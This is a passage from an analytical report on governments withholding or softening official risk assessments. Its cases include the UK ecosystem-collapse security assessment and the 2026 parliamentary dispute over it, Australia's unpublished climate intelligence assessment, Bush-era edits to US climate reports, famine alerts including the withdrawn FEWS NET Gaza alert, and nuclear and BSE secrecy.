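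Chandler also said that the basic evidence on ecosystem collapse was not new, but the security framing was. She reported that people in several parts of government had brought up the assessment in strategy meetings with her organisation. Publishing even a short version seems to have helped it circulate within the government that wrote it.

The committee then invited ministers from the environment department, the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office to a hearing on 8 July, but by the end no part of government had accepted responsibility for the assessment. Creagh attended for the environment department, and the Foreign Office sent an official. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates national security assessments, declined to appear and told the committee that the assessment was an environment department publication. In the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from the hearing,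 Creagh called it a "cross-Government" document that belonged to no single department. She said she had not commissioned it, didn't know who had, and believed it predated the government elected in 2024.

When MPs asked why they could not see the full version, Creagh first discussed a different paper, an internal "futures" report from her department. She then said that documents go through many versions until the government publishes "version 32". Toby Perkins, the committee's chair, did not accept that the published text was simply a later draft. He said that many members had seen a leaked copy of a longer assessment, as had The Times and ITV, and that officials had refused to show it to the committee even under strict confidentiality. Creagh replied that she could not comment on different versions.

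Her main defence to MPs was that the published version was "enough to be going on with", and she denied that the dispute had held up any work. The government had published an environmental improvement plan in December and a land use framework in March, and in June it had launched a taskforce on the security risks of climate change and nature loss. A government can act on a threat without publishing everything it knows, but MPs were asking whether the action matched the government's own view of the danger, which they could not judge from a list of measures.

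Creagh wrote to the committee on 14 July. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Under Secretary of State for Nature* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks Parliament, quotes her as rejecting the suggestion that the government had "briefed the media on information withheld from the Committee". Her denial can be true even if journalists had the document, because someone may have leaked it without permission. Ares and colleagues quote the government as adding that it does not disclose details of process when that could harm national security, international relations or the integrity of its assessments.

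Those are serious reasons for keeping the full text off the internet, but much weaker reasons for not letting MPs read it in confidence. The House of Lords committee had read the Official-Sensitive version of the whole national risk assessment in confidence in 2021. The longer ecosystem text had also already leaked, so showing it to a dozen or so MPs would have added little risk.

The committee wrote back on 15 July. According to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Under Secretary of State for Nature* (2026), it had moved on to the government's response, complaining that the environment department was not represented on the new taskforce and that ministers were barely coordinating their positions for three UN environmental conferences. A further ministerial letter, dated 29 July and listed as the Environmental Audit Committee's *Letter from Under-Secretary of State* (2026), was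 published on 2 September, the day before MPs debated the assessment.

For that debate, Green Alliance's *Biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (2026) suggested that MPs ask the government to publish the full assessment or explain why it would not. Novara Media's *Zack Polanski Demands Full Release of Report Warning of Ecosystem Collapse* (2026) reported that the Green Party's leader was still calling for the unredacted text on 9 September, after the debate.

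Campaigners had meanwhile gathered about 138,000 signatures for a petition asking the government to hold a televised emergency briefing on climate and nature. More than 70 MPs attended the debate on the petition on 16 November. The climate minister, Katie White, did not commit to a briefing but agreed to meet the organisers, according to *130,000 voices spark nature and climate debate in Parliament* (2026) by the RSPB, a bird conservation charity that had backed the petition. A televised briefing by independent experts would reach far more people than a leaked report, but it would not reveal what the government's own analysts had concluded.

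### Australia's unpublished assessment

Before the May 2022 election, Australia's Labor Party promised to have the country's intelligence chiefs assess the security risks of climate change. After winning, it gave the job to the Office of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies and advises the prime minister. The office delivered its assessment in late 2022, but the government has not published it.

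The government defends the secrecy by saying that the assessment is classified intelligence advice. This has some merit because an honest assessment of how climate change could destabilise Asia and the Pacific would have to discuss neighbouring governments, and some of them would take offence. But the risk of offence is a reason to withhold only the passages that would cause it, and the government has not released a version without them.

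The Australian government gave selected members of parliament a confidential briefing on its classified climate assessment. They could question the analysts but, like the House of Lords committee in Britain, could not discuss what they had learned. A Senate committee has called for a declassified version, as have former military leaders, including Admiral Chris Barrie, who once commanded the Australian Defence Force. These leaders are harder to dismiss than most campaigners because they have spent their careers handling secrets.

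Requesters can't use Australian FOI law to get around the government's decision. The law exempts the Office of National Intelligence entirely, along with documents that originated there and that other departments now hold. A requester therefore has no opportunity to argue that release would be in the public interest.

The Australian government did publish a different assessment in September 2025, produced by the Australian Climate Service, a partnership of civilian agencies. The National Climate Risk Assessment estimated that 1.5 million people would live in areas exposed to coastal flooding and sea level rise by 2050, and that heat deaths in Sydney would rise by more than 400% if the world warmed by 3°C. It also covered defence and national security as one of eight national systems at risk.

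Laybourn told the British committee in May 2026 that Australia had chosen not to publish its security assessment, but that some of its content had since appeared in another one. He didn't name the later assessment, but he probably meant the 2025 one. If he is right, the secrecy does Australians less harm now than it did in 2022. They know a good deal about the danger to their own coasts and cities, but much less about what their intelligence analysts expect to happen in neighbouring countries.

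The 2025 release contained plenty of bad news about the climate, which also counts against the idea that the Australian government simply wanted to hide such news. The government published it three days before announcing its 2035 emissions target, when alarming findings would help to justify the policy. The intelligence assessment never had a similar political use.

### American edits and intelligence estimates

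The best evidence of softening comes from the United States, because the edited drafts became public. In June 2005 The New York Times published details of handwritten changes that Philip Cooney, chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality under President George W. Bush, had made to government climate reports. Cooney had previously worked for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group. Rick Piltz, who had resigned from the federal climate research programme that March, supplied the documents.

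Some of Cooney's changes were small, such as inserting "extremely" where scientists had called it "difficult" to attribute ecological changes to a changing climate. Others removed whole findings. He crossed out a passage on shrinking glaciers and snowpack, writing in the margin that it strayed into speculation.

In 2007, a Democratic-controlled committee of the House of Representatives reported that it had found 294 edits by Cooney and his colleagues to the strategic plan for federal climate research. Of these, 181 exaggerated or emphasised scientific uncertainty and 113 played down the human contribution to warming. The committee counted only these two kinds of edit, so the total doesn't show how one-sided the editing was overall. In 2003, the Environmental Protection Agency dropped the climate section from a report after the White House rewrote it. Agency staff had warned in a memo that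 the revised text no longer represented the scientific consensus.

The White House described the editing as normal review by several agencies. Cooney told Congress that he had relied on a 2001 report by the National Academy of Sciences and had been aligning the documents with the president's policy. Officials are entitled to do that with a policy paper, but these documents described the state of the science, and readers could not tell that a White House lawyer had changed the scientists' wording. The reports were already public, so an FOI request for them would not have revealed the changes.

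American intelligence agencies also studied the subject, and in June 2008 they completed an assessment of the security implications of climate change up to 2030. The assessment is still classified, but Thomas Fingar, the government's most senior intelligence analyst, summarised its main conclusions in public testimony to Congress that month. He said that climate change alone was unlikely to cause any state to fail by 2030, but that it would worsen poverty, social tension and weak government in places that already suffered from them.

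In 2019 the White House refused to approve written testimony on climate security that Rod Schoonover, an intelligence analyst at the State Department, had prepared for the House Intelligence Committee. White House officials objected to the science in it. Schoonover spoke at the hearing anyway, without submitting the text, and resigned soon afterwards. Two years later he led a study of ecological security for an American think tank, and the British analysts cited it in their own assessment.

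President Biden ordered a new intelligence estimate on climate change within days of taking office in January 2021, and his administration published it in October. The analysts expected that in the period to 2040 countries would argue over who should cut emissions, disputes over water and migration would increase, and instability would be worst in the poor countries least able to adapt. They named 11 countries of particular concern, including India, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Iraq and North Korea, and discussed the rivers that India and Pakistan share.

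The American estimate covered a subject close to the one the British government reportedly cut, though it was milder than the reported British text and had no scenario of nuclear war over water. Even so, its publication shows that a government can publish an intelligence judgement about named countries, including friendly ones, without obvious damage to its relations with them. Like Australia's civilian assessment, it came out at a convenient moment, ten days before a UN climate summit at which Biden wanted other countries to promise more.

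Publication depended on who was president. In March 2025, under President Trump, the intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual public threat assessment. When a senator asked about the omission, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said the agencies had focused on the most direct and serious threats. Analysts could in good faith rank climate change below other threats, so the omission alone proves little. It is more suspicious given that the group that wrote *Global Trends* was abolished five months later.

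### A report required by law

Since 1990, US law has required the government to give the president and Congress a scientific assessment of global change, including its effects on the country, at least every four years. Hundreds of scientists contribute to this National Climate Assessment. The George W. Bush administration missed the deadline for the second edition, and environmental groups sued. In 2007 a federal judge ordered the government to produce the assessment, and it did so in May 2008.

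The government also met this duty during Trump's first term. In November 2018, 13 federal agencies published an assessment that contradicted much of what the president had been saying about the climate. The administration released it on the Friday after Thanksgiving, when few Americans follow the news, and Trump said he did not believe its economic findings. But its conclusions were intact, and the press also covered the odd timing.

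In April 2025 the second Trump administration intervened at a much earlier stage. It ended the contract that provided most of the assessment's staff, then dismissed by email the nearly 400 scientists and other experts who had volunteered to write the next edition. It told them it was re-evaluating the assessment's scope under the 1990 law. At the end of June, the website that hosted the previous editions went offline. NASA first said it would host them, but two weeks later said it had no legal obligation to do so.

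Dismissing every author at once is a strange way to change a report's scope, although reviewing the scope is lawful and a new administration may have honest objections to how its predecessor organised the work. The dismissals also mean that there is no finished text for anyone to leak or request, so they keep findings from the public more effectively than any of Cooney's edits did. The fifth edition came out in November 2023, so the next is due by November 2027, and in 2025 the government had not yet missed the deadline. The law still requires the report, but it leaves the choice of authors to the government.

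### How much the law mattered

Legal differences between the three countries affected what the public saw. A British think tank could make an FOI request, and the government published 14 pages. No Australian could make an equivalent request, and the intelligence assessment has stayed secret for about four years. American law forced an unwilling government to publish its scientific assessment in 2008 and again in 2018. But none of these laws compelled a government to release a full intelligence assessment, and the United States published one in 2021 because the president wanted to.

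All three governments were more open about physical damage than about its political consequences. Australia published findings on heat deaths in Sydney but not on instability in neighbouring countries, and Britain published findings on dying reefs but not on the effects on British politics. Some of this is ordinary diplomatic caution, but it leaves a gap in public knowledge, because climate scientists outside government can estimate flooding and crop losses but lack the intelligence that governments use to judge how other states would react.

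Of the three countries, only the United States has a record of edits to the science itself, in Cooney's marked-up drafts. British and Australian officials may have behaved better, or they may have made similar edits that no whistleblower like Rick Piltz has exposed. The British government could resolve part of this doubt fairly easily by letting the Environmental Audit Committee compare the two versions in private and report whether the shorter one is a fair summary.

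## Food supply and famine warnings

The "futures" report that Mary Creagh brought up at the July 2026 hearing warns about Britain's own food and water. A small team of civil servants who studied long-term risks wrote it under the title *The status of Defra's critical systems to 2030 and beyond* (Defra is the environment department). The government has never published it, so almost everything the public knows about it comes from one newspaper article.

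### The unpublished report on critical systems

FarmingUK's *UK food supply at risk of 'catastrophic failure' by 2030, report warns* (2026) summarises what The Times reported on 24 March. According to the report, it was "almost certain" that essential systems, including food, water and trade, were on a "decline and collapse trajectory". There was also "a realistic possibility" that by 2030 the food system, water and natural ecosystems would be "at strategic risk of catastrophic failure".

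The second judgement is weaker than it looks because it gives a slightly less than even chance of being at risk of failure, and the reported wording gives no probability for failure itself. Politicians tend to drop this qualification. In Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), the Green MP Adrian Ramsay tells the prime minister that food and water systems are "at risk of catastrophic failure from 2030". In the version on his website, they are "on course for" catastrophic failure.

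Ramsay also says the team wrote the report for the government that would take office after the 2024 election, but that officials left it out of the handover briefings. Caroline Lucas, a former Green Party leader, makes the same claim in The Nerve and sees a pattern of suppression. Both probably rely on The Times for this claim, so her account adds little independent support.

Before the article appeared, the campaigner Rupert Read had asked for the report under freedom of information law. Read writes in *The Alarm Bell of Food Security was Suppressed for Two Years* that the government replied that it had no record of it. There are possible innocent explanations for this reply, although it looks bad. Read does not reproduce his request, and its wording may have led officials to look in the wrong place. The department had also closed its Futures Team in March 2025 without renaming or transferring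 it, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2026), so perhaps nobody knew where the files were.

Officials can also read a request too narrowly. In April 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office ruled on an unrelated request to the same department for minutes of ministers' meetings (*Department For Environment, Food And Rural Affairs (DEFRA)*, 2026). Officials had left out a "meeting note" because they did not count it as minutes, and the Commissioner disagreed. Anyone who doubts a "not held" reply can complain in the same way, and the Commissioner will ask what searches officials made. In this case the complaint should be easy to settle, because ministers have since read the document.

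On 4 June 2026 Creagh told MPs that she had not seen the report but believed the farming minister had, according to Westminster Brief's *Global Biodiversity Loss and Ecosystem Collapse* (2026). Six days later Keir Starmer, then prime minister, ignored Ramsay's request to publish it. At the July hearing, transcribed in Beyond the Vote's *National security assessment and COP-17* (2026), Ramsay said the report was "equally stark" and had apparently been suppressed as well. Creagh, who had read it by then, replied that she "was not impressed, frankly". She described it as very early work from 2022 that nobody had completed, quality-assured or adopted as government analysis.

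### Suppressed report or weak draft?

Only a finished assessment can count as suppressed. If Creagh's description is accurate, this report doesn't qualify, however alarming it is.

The known facts fit either account. The Times dated the report to 2024 and Creagh dated it to 2022. Both could be right if the team started in 2022 and was still revising the text two years later, but "very early" would then describe the later version poorly. If the team wrote it to brief a new government, someone presumably thought it was nearly good enough to show to ministers. However, officials would also leave a paper out of the handover briefings if it had failed review. "Almost certain" is a very strong phrase for something as vague as a "decline and collapse trajectory", which gives Creagh's doubts some support, although she admitted she was judging the paper as a non-scientist.

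A few internal records would probably settle it:

- the note that commissioned the report, and the dates of each version
- any comments from reviewers
- the emails about what to include in the handover briefings
- the record of the searches for Read's request.

Creagh would have the better case if reviewers had found errors in the method before anyone outside asked for the report, and Ramsay would if a senior official had approved it and someone then removed it because of its tone or timing. The department's next step also matters, since officials who find a paper on the national food supply badly argued have good reason to commission a better one. When Ramsay asked at the hearing to see any updated assessment, Creagh answered with a list of environmental policies.

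The public has one good independent source on the subject, the National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (September 2026). The report found that food supplies had held up through Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and cyber-attacks on retailers, mostly without much government help. But the environment department was less confident that businesses could withstand shocks unaided over the next five to ten years. After a 2023 exercise on a national power cut, the organisers recommended a detailed emergency plan for food. The department decided that a full plan would cost too much for such an unlikely event, and is writing a more basic one.

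The auditors do not test the claim about 2030, but they show that food businesses and local emergency planners lack information. No food business has seen the department's "playbook" for food disruption, and most local emergency planning forums have no specific plan for food. The National Audit Office recommended being more open about planning assumptions and testing them with councils and industry. Councils also lacked information about the pandemic exercises.

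### Operation Yellowhammer

Britain has published planning assumptions about food before, but only because MPs forced it to. Operation Yellowhammer was the government's programme to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. In August 2019, with departure due on 31 October, someone leaked its planning assumptions to The Sunday Times.

Officials expected most of the trouble to begin at the Channel ports. They assumed that 50–85% of lorries might not be ready for French customs, which could cut traffic to 40–60% of its usual level within a day. Three-quarters of Britain's medicines came by that route. Some expired too quickly for companies to stockpile, and significant disruption might last six months. Officials also expected less fresh food, less choice and higher prices just before Christmas, with a risk of panic buying, but no overall food shortage. Headlines such as InDaily's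 *UK to face food, fuel shortages under no-deal Brexit* (2019) omitted the distinction between reduced choice and an overall shortage.

The Sunday Times reported these as the most likely effects of leaving without a deal. Michael Gove, the minister in charge of the preparations, suggested that the papers were outdated and described "the very, very worst situation" (Honeycombe-Foster, 2019, *Michael Gove says no-deal Brexit will cause 'bumps in the road'*). His claim that they were outdated was weak, because the document was dated 2 August, after Boris Johnson had become prime minister, and the BBC's *Brexit* (2019) traced it to the latest internal planning. The government later said that officials had drawn up most of the assumptions under the previous prime minister, which may be true but doesn't make them out of date.

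It is harder to say who was right about likelihood. The leaked copy of the UK government's *Operation Yellowhammer* (2019) was headed "Base scenario", and the Scottish Government said its copy was a base scenario too. The official release has only the heading "Reasonable Worst Case Planning Assumptions". A line-by-line comparison of the leaked and released texts shows that most of the other differences are small changes of wording.

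The UK government said in its *Yellowhammer Factsheet* (2019) that "base scenario" referred to fixed starting points, such as the departure date, on which officials built a worst case. It also noted that in March 2019 the National Audit Office had described departments as working to a reasonable worst case. This is fairly good evidence, because the auditors wrote it five months before the leak.

But only parts of the text read like a worst case. Officials gave an explicit worst case for lorry delays (up to two and a half days), but they also wrote that "Demand for energy will be met", which can hardly be one. They gave almost no probabilities, so readers could not tell which statements to treat as likely, and both the newspaper and the minister could find support in the same six pages.

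On 9 September the House of Commons voted by 311 to 302 for a "humble address", a formal request to the monarch that ministers by convention treat as an order to hand over documents. Two days later Gove released the assumptions in the UK government's *Government Response to the Humble Address Motion* (2019). He refused the other half of the request, for advisers' messages about the suspension of Parliament, partly on the grounds that it was unfair to the officials named. He defended secrecy in general by saying that ministers need frank advice in private. He did not mention panic buying, which would have been a better reason for caution about this document.

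Gove also blacked out one paragraph as commercially sensitive, but the leak had already revealed it. Officials had written that the government's plan to charge no tariff on imported petrol would inadvertently lead two refineries to close, eliminating about 2,000 jobs and setting off strikes that would disrupt fuel supplies for a week or two. The forecast was clearly commercially sensitive, but it was also embarrassing because the government's own policy would cause the closures. Gove did offer to let Privy Counsellors, who are mostly senior politicians, read the full text in person, which was more access than the Environmental Audit Committee got in 2026.

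Britain left with a deal in January 2020, so nobody found out how accurate the assumptions were. The vote succeeded because Johnson had no working majority in the Commons. Such motions are not a reliable way to get an assessment released, because a government with a secure majority can usually defeat them.

### How analysts classify a famine

Famine analysts avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on numerical definitions in advance. Governments, UN agencies and aid organisations use a five-phase scale called the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). An area is in a given phase if at least 20% of its households are in that phase or a worse one, and analysts check this against malnutrition and death rates. These are the main thresholds:

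| Phase | Acute malnutrition in young children | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | under 5% | under 0.5 |
| 2. Stressed | 5–10% | under 0.5 |
| 3. Crisis | 10–15% | 0.5–1 |
| 4. Emergency | 15–30% | 1–2 |
| 5. Famine | 30% or more | 2 or more |

USAID's *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) Explainer for Acute Food Insecurity* (2023) sets out the household rule phase by phase. A rate of two deaths per 10,000 people per day would kill about 7% of the population over a year.

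The word "famine" applies only to areas. IPC (2025) explains that a household can be in Phase 5 ("catastrophe") in an area that is not in famine. This happens when fewer than 20% of the area's households are as badly off, or when malnutrition and deaths have not yet reached the famine thresholds. Large numbers of people can therefore starve before analysts may classify an area as in famine.

This precision depends on surveys, and a government or armed group can make a famine impossible to confirm by stopping surveyors from counting deaths. The third edition of the technical manual, IPC (2019), added fuller rules for famine and for areas that aid workers can barely reach. When analysts have clear evidence for two of the three thresholds, they can infer that the area has probably passed the third and classify a famine.

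### The withdrawn alert on northern Gaza

The US government set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after famine in Ethiopia, to forecast where people would need food aid. Its foreign aid agency, USAID, funded the network. On 23 December 2024 the network issued an alert on North Gaza, the territory's northernmost governorate, where Israel had blocked nearly all food deliveries for almost 80 days. Its analysts judged it highly likely that the area had already passed the famine thresholds for food and malnutrition. They expected deaths to pass the third threshold between January and March, with 2 to 15 people dying each day.

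The next day, Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called the alert irresponsible. He said it relied on a population estimate of 65,000–75,000, and that only 7,000–15,000 civilians remained. USAID asked for a retraction, and the network took the alert down for review. USAID said it had raised the discrepancy before publication and that the network had published the alert without resolving it.

Lew's figure was probably closer to the truth, since UN estimates had also fallen to around 10,000–15,000 by then. But famine thresholds are rates, so a smaller population does not rule out a famine. The threshold is 15 deaths a day among 75,000 people and 2 a day among 10,000. The network's forecast ranged from 2 to 15 deaths a day, which suggests that its analysts had allowed for the uncertainty about the population. However, the same amount of food goes further among fewer people, and the analysts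 needed to explain how that affected their conclusion.

USAID was entitled to ask for that explanation, but a correction would have supplied it. The US government, which demanded the retraction, was arming Israel and had been negotiating with it over aid. A disagreement earlier that year set a better precedent. In May 2024, FEWS NET concluded that famine was "possible, if not likely" in northern Gaza. The following month, a panel of independent experts convened by the IPC disagreed, partly because FEWS NET had not counted some commercial and private food deliveries. The panel published its reasons and the original analysis stayed available, so anyone could compare them.

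FEWS NET planned to reissue its December alert on Gaza in January. A ceasefire began on 19 January 2025, and the next day President Trump took office and froze foreign aid. By the end of the month the network had stopped work and its website, including years of past reports, was offline. The freeze covered nearly all American aid, so the alert is unlikely to have been the reason for the shutdown. The network partly resumed work around mid-2025.

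In August 2025 the IPC confirmed a famine in Gaza, as UNICEF USA notes. That finding covered the area around Gaza City and came after a new blockade, so it doesn't show that the December alert was right about the far north.

### Political influence in other famines

Daniel Maxwell of Tufts University and Peter Hailey of the Centre for Humanitarian Change, a research group in Nairobi, have made the broadest study of this kind of pressure. Their 2020 synthesis compares Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. For each country, they read the assessments and interviewed people who collected, analysed or used the data.

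Interference could start during data collection. Governments and armed groups kept surveyors out of the worst-hit places, and decision-makers could then treat missing data as a sign that nothing was wrong. Once analysts had results, officials could delay their release or bargain over the reported number of people in need. Analysts also came under direct pressure, and some censored themselves because they feared losing their jobs or their organisation's permission to work in the country. The IPC's procedure can let a government hold up a finding it dislikes, because national teams often include the host government and work by consensus.

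Maxwell and Hailey found that some of the pressure was towards more severe conclusions. Aid agencies use these figures to raise money, which gives them a reason to prefer higher ones.

Their method can show how interference works, but not how common it is. They chose severe crises, several in countries at war, where one would expect the most interference. Much of the evidence is confidential testimony, some of it presumably from people who had lost an argument about the numbers. Nobody can calculate how far the pressure moved a classification without knowing what analysts would have concluded otherwise. Still, people in six quite different countries described similar tactics, which makes it unlikely that all their accounts came from private grudges.

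### The end of the American hunger survey

Governments can also stop measuring hunger at home. Since 1995 the US government had asked a large sample of households each year whether they had run short of money for food, skipped meals or gone hungry. In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture announced that it would end its annual report on the survey after the edition covering 2024.

The department called the report "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous" and said it did nothing but "fear monger". It also argued that the survey questions were subjective, and that food insecurity had stayed virtually unchanged from 2019 to 2023 while spending on food stamps had risen steeply. The objection about subjectivity has some merit, since the survey records people's accounts of their own situation rather than what they ate. The claim that food insecurity stayed virtually unchanged is wrong,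 because the department's own figures show the share of food-insecure households rising from 10.5% to 13.5% over those years.

The timing also invites suspicion, because Trump had signed deep cuts to food stamps two months earlier, and the next few surveys would have been the simplest way to see whether more people were going hungry as a result. If the department's main concern had been subjective questions, it could have asked better ones alongside the old ones for a year or two to keep the figures comparable. It did release the 2024 edition at the end of December 2025, so it did not suppress a finished report.

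## Nuclear power and BSE: when the assessor also promotes the industry

The US Department of Agriculture ran the food stamp programme as well as the hunger survey, so a bad result reflected on its own work. Officials face a similar conflict when they judge the dangers of an industry that their government wants to succeed. Nuclear officials in the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan faced it, as did the British agriculture ministry when cattle began dying of BSE ("mad cow disease"). Governments that test AI models face it too, because they want their AI companies to prosper.

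### The unpublished American reactor study

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. Three years later, while preparing a law to cover the industry's liability for accidents, Congress asked how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory worked out what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The AEC published the results as WASH-740, a report that became popular with anti-nuclear campaigners.

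In 1964 the congressional committee on atomic energy asked for an update. The AEC badly wanted to refute the original, but the new figures were worse. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives both sets:

| Worst-case estimate | 1957 study | 1964–65 update |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 |
| Injuries | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |

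Estimated deaths rose about thirteenfold, while estimated injuries and damage slightly more than doubled. Wellock (2021), the official historian of the AEC's successor as safety regulator, explains in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the figures rose simply because reactors had become larger and produced more radioactive material.

The AEC hoped to put these figures in context by showing how unlikely such an accident was. Reactors had so little operating history that the contractor it hired could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in every 500 years of reactor operation. For a future fleet of 1,000 reactors, that limit would allow two major accidents a year. A second method, which relied partly on judgement, gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor per year. The AEC's regulatory staff thought both estimates were useless,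 and the AEC did not publish the update.

Wellock says the AEC withheld the results because its probability estimates had failed. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, says the AEC covered them up because it feared public opposition to new reactors. Both motives may have played a part. An estimated death toll without a credible probability can mislead people, but the AEC had published one in 1957, along with an admission that nobody knew the true odds. The main change since then was that the estimated death toll was much larger.

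People outside the AEC knew the update existed. The AEC refused to give it to campaigners, and then to Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, but promised him a completely new study instead. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups, threatened to sue, and the AEC's leaders decided they had to release it. WISE credits the release to a freedom of information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. That request may well have been part of the same effort.

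By then the AEC had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probabilities properly. According to a staff member's notebook, James Ramey, an influential commissioner, joked about the study in January 1973, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Ramey agreed to the full study that May, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate that the chance of a serious meltdown was one in a million. Rasmussen had done little of the analysis at that point, but in September he told Congress that the earlier casualty figures were "far from reality".

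In August 1974, Rasmussen's team published a draft that put the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000, about 60 times the rough estimate. The team deserves credit for reporting such an unwelcome number, since the AEC had wanted the study largely for public relations. The team also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. A small leak and human error led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

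Rasmussen was probably right that the old casualty figures were too high. In 2011 the new regulator was drafting a study which suggested that a meltdown would release far less radioactive caesium, and kill far fewer people, than the regulator's earlier estimates implied. Yirka (2011) reported that the Union of Concerned Scientists had obtained this draft, too, through a freedom of information request. If the AEC had published its update in 1965, outside scientists could have started looking for the errors eight years earlier.

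### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

The Soviet ministry that designed the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, also contained the nuclear safety regulator until 1984. The RBMK had two dangerous flaws. The first was that, under some conditions, boiling in its cooling water increased the reactor's power, which caused more boiling. This happened because water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, and steam absorbs fewer.

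The second flaw was in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to stop the reaction. A length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water, hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and power there could rise before it fell. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), written by an international group of safety experts, describes who knew about these flaws. It includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, an engineer who had worked at Chernobyl. On 30 November 1975, an RBMK near Leningrad had an accident that released radioactivity. Officials said the cause was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But the ministry also set up an expert commission, which in 1976 called for urgent work on the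 steam problem, and the country's leading nuclear institute argued for an additional, faster shutdown system. Shteynberg's commission concluded that these experts had understood that the design was at fault, and that nobody told the people in charge of running the reactors.

The cause of the Leningrad accident was hidden, but the designers did warn plants about the rod flaw. Engineers discovered it in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and the same tests showed it at Chernobyl's Unit 4. The chief designer told every plant with an RBMK and proposed limiting how many rods operators could raise fully. Nobody then put the limit into the operating instructions or explained to staff why it mattered. According to the IAEA group, many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

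On 26 April 1986, Chernobyl's operators ran a test at low power with nearly all the control rods raised. This broke a rule requiring the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. The operators thought the rule was meant to keep power even across the reactor, and did not know that breaking it could make the emergency shutdown increase the power. When they pressed the shutdown button, the descending rods probably turned an unstable situation into a disaster.

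Shteynberg's commission thought that operators who understood the danger might have behaved differently. Shteynberg had some reason to sympathise with his former colleagues, but the international experts broadly accepted the finding about missing information. The experts still blamed the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different condition from the one planned.

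There is no record of an official deciding to hide the flaws to protect the nuclear programme, but there is evidence that the programme's needs influenced safety decisions. The designers rejected the usual rapid shutdown for most emergencies because the electricity grid depended on these plants, and the IAEA group found the regulator too weak to resist pressure for production.

Soviet officials withheld information again after the accident. In August 1986, Valeriy Legasov presented the government's account to foreign experts in Vienna. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he blamed the operators, saying their flagrant violations had turned the reactor's drawbacks into a disaster. But by early June, the government's own inquiry had received reports of design defects, and engineers had announced changes to the other reactors within six weeks of the accident. Soviet experts acknowledged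 the rod flaw abroad only in 1987, after Western analysts had worked out that something like it must exist. A plausible but unproven motive for the delay is that an earlier admission would have raised doubts about more than a dozen similar reactors that the country depended on.

### Fukushima's worst-case scenario

The Japanese government withheld an assessment during the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident. Three reactors melted down after the tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off cooling at the plant. Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo how much worse the accident could get. Kondo chaired the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which helps set the country's nuclear policy.

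*Tokyo exodus nuke report's worst scenario* (The Japan Times, 2012) summarises the worst-case scenario that Kondo delivered on 25 March. Areas up to 170 km from the plant might become permanent evacuation zones, and the government might have to help people who chose to leave areas up to 250 km away, including central Tokyo. Tens of millions of people might have needed to move, according to an Associated Press report in The Korea Times (2012), which also said that officials kept the document secret because they feared widespread panic. The Mainichi, a Japanese newspaper, revealed the outline in December 2011, and The Japan Times then obtained a copy under Japan's information disclosure law.

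Kondo defended the secrecy. In The Japan Times' *Crisis never came close to scenario meriting Tokyo evacuation* (2012), he calls the scenario "total fiction" that he wrote to work out how to stop the accident escalating. It assumed, for example, that the wind would carry the radioactive material towards Tokyo. In the Daily Herald's *Japan official faults nuke design, defends secrecy*, he argues that the authorities would have had as much as a week or two to widen the evacuation if the worst had started to happen.

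That is a decent argument for waiting a few days. Research on disasters suggests that mass panic is rarer than officials expect, but traffic leaving Tokyo could still have blocked roads that people nearer the plant needed. However, a week or two is enough time to move millions of people only if someone has already planned the evacuation, and local officials cannot plan one if they do not know it might be needed. The argument also weakens once the danger has passed, and the government withheld the scenario for about nine months.

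The public statements were a bigger problem than the missing document. The Star-Advertiser's *Officials feared evacuation of Tokyo after 2011 tsunami* reports an independent inquiry's finding that officials privately feared a "devil's chain reaction" while assuring people that everything was under control. A government can keep an extreme scenario private and still admit that it doesn't know whether things will get worse. Nobody can properly reconstruct how ministers weighed these choices, because a crisis task force under the prime minister kept no records of its meetings (Quintana, 2012).

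Fukushima is the weakest evidence that promoting an industry leads to secrecy. Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, but officials would probably have feared panic just as much over a chemical leak. Kondo also wrote a very alarming assessment even though his commission had helped build up the industry.

### BSE and the campaign of reassurance

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both farming and much of food safety. In late 1986, its vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease that cattle caught from feed containing the remains of other animals. For roughly the first half of 1987, the ministry's veterinary service restricted what outside vets and researchers could learn about the disease, partly out of concern for exports.

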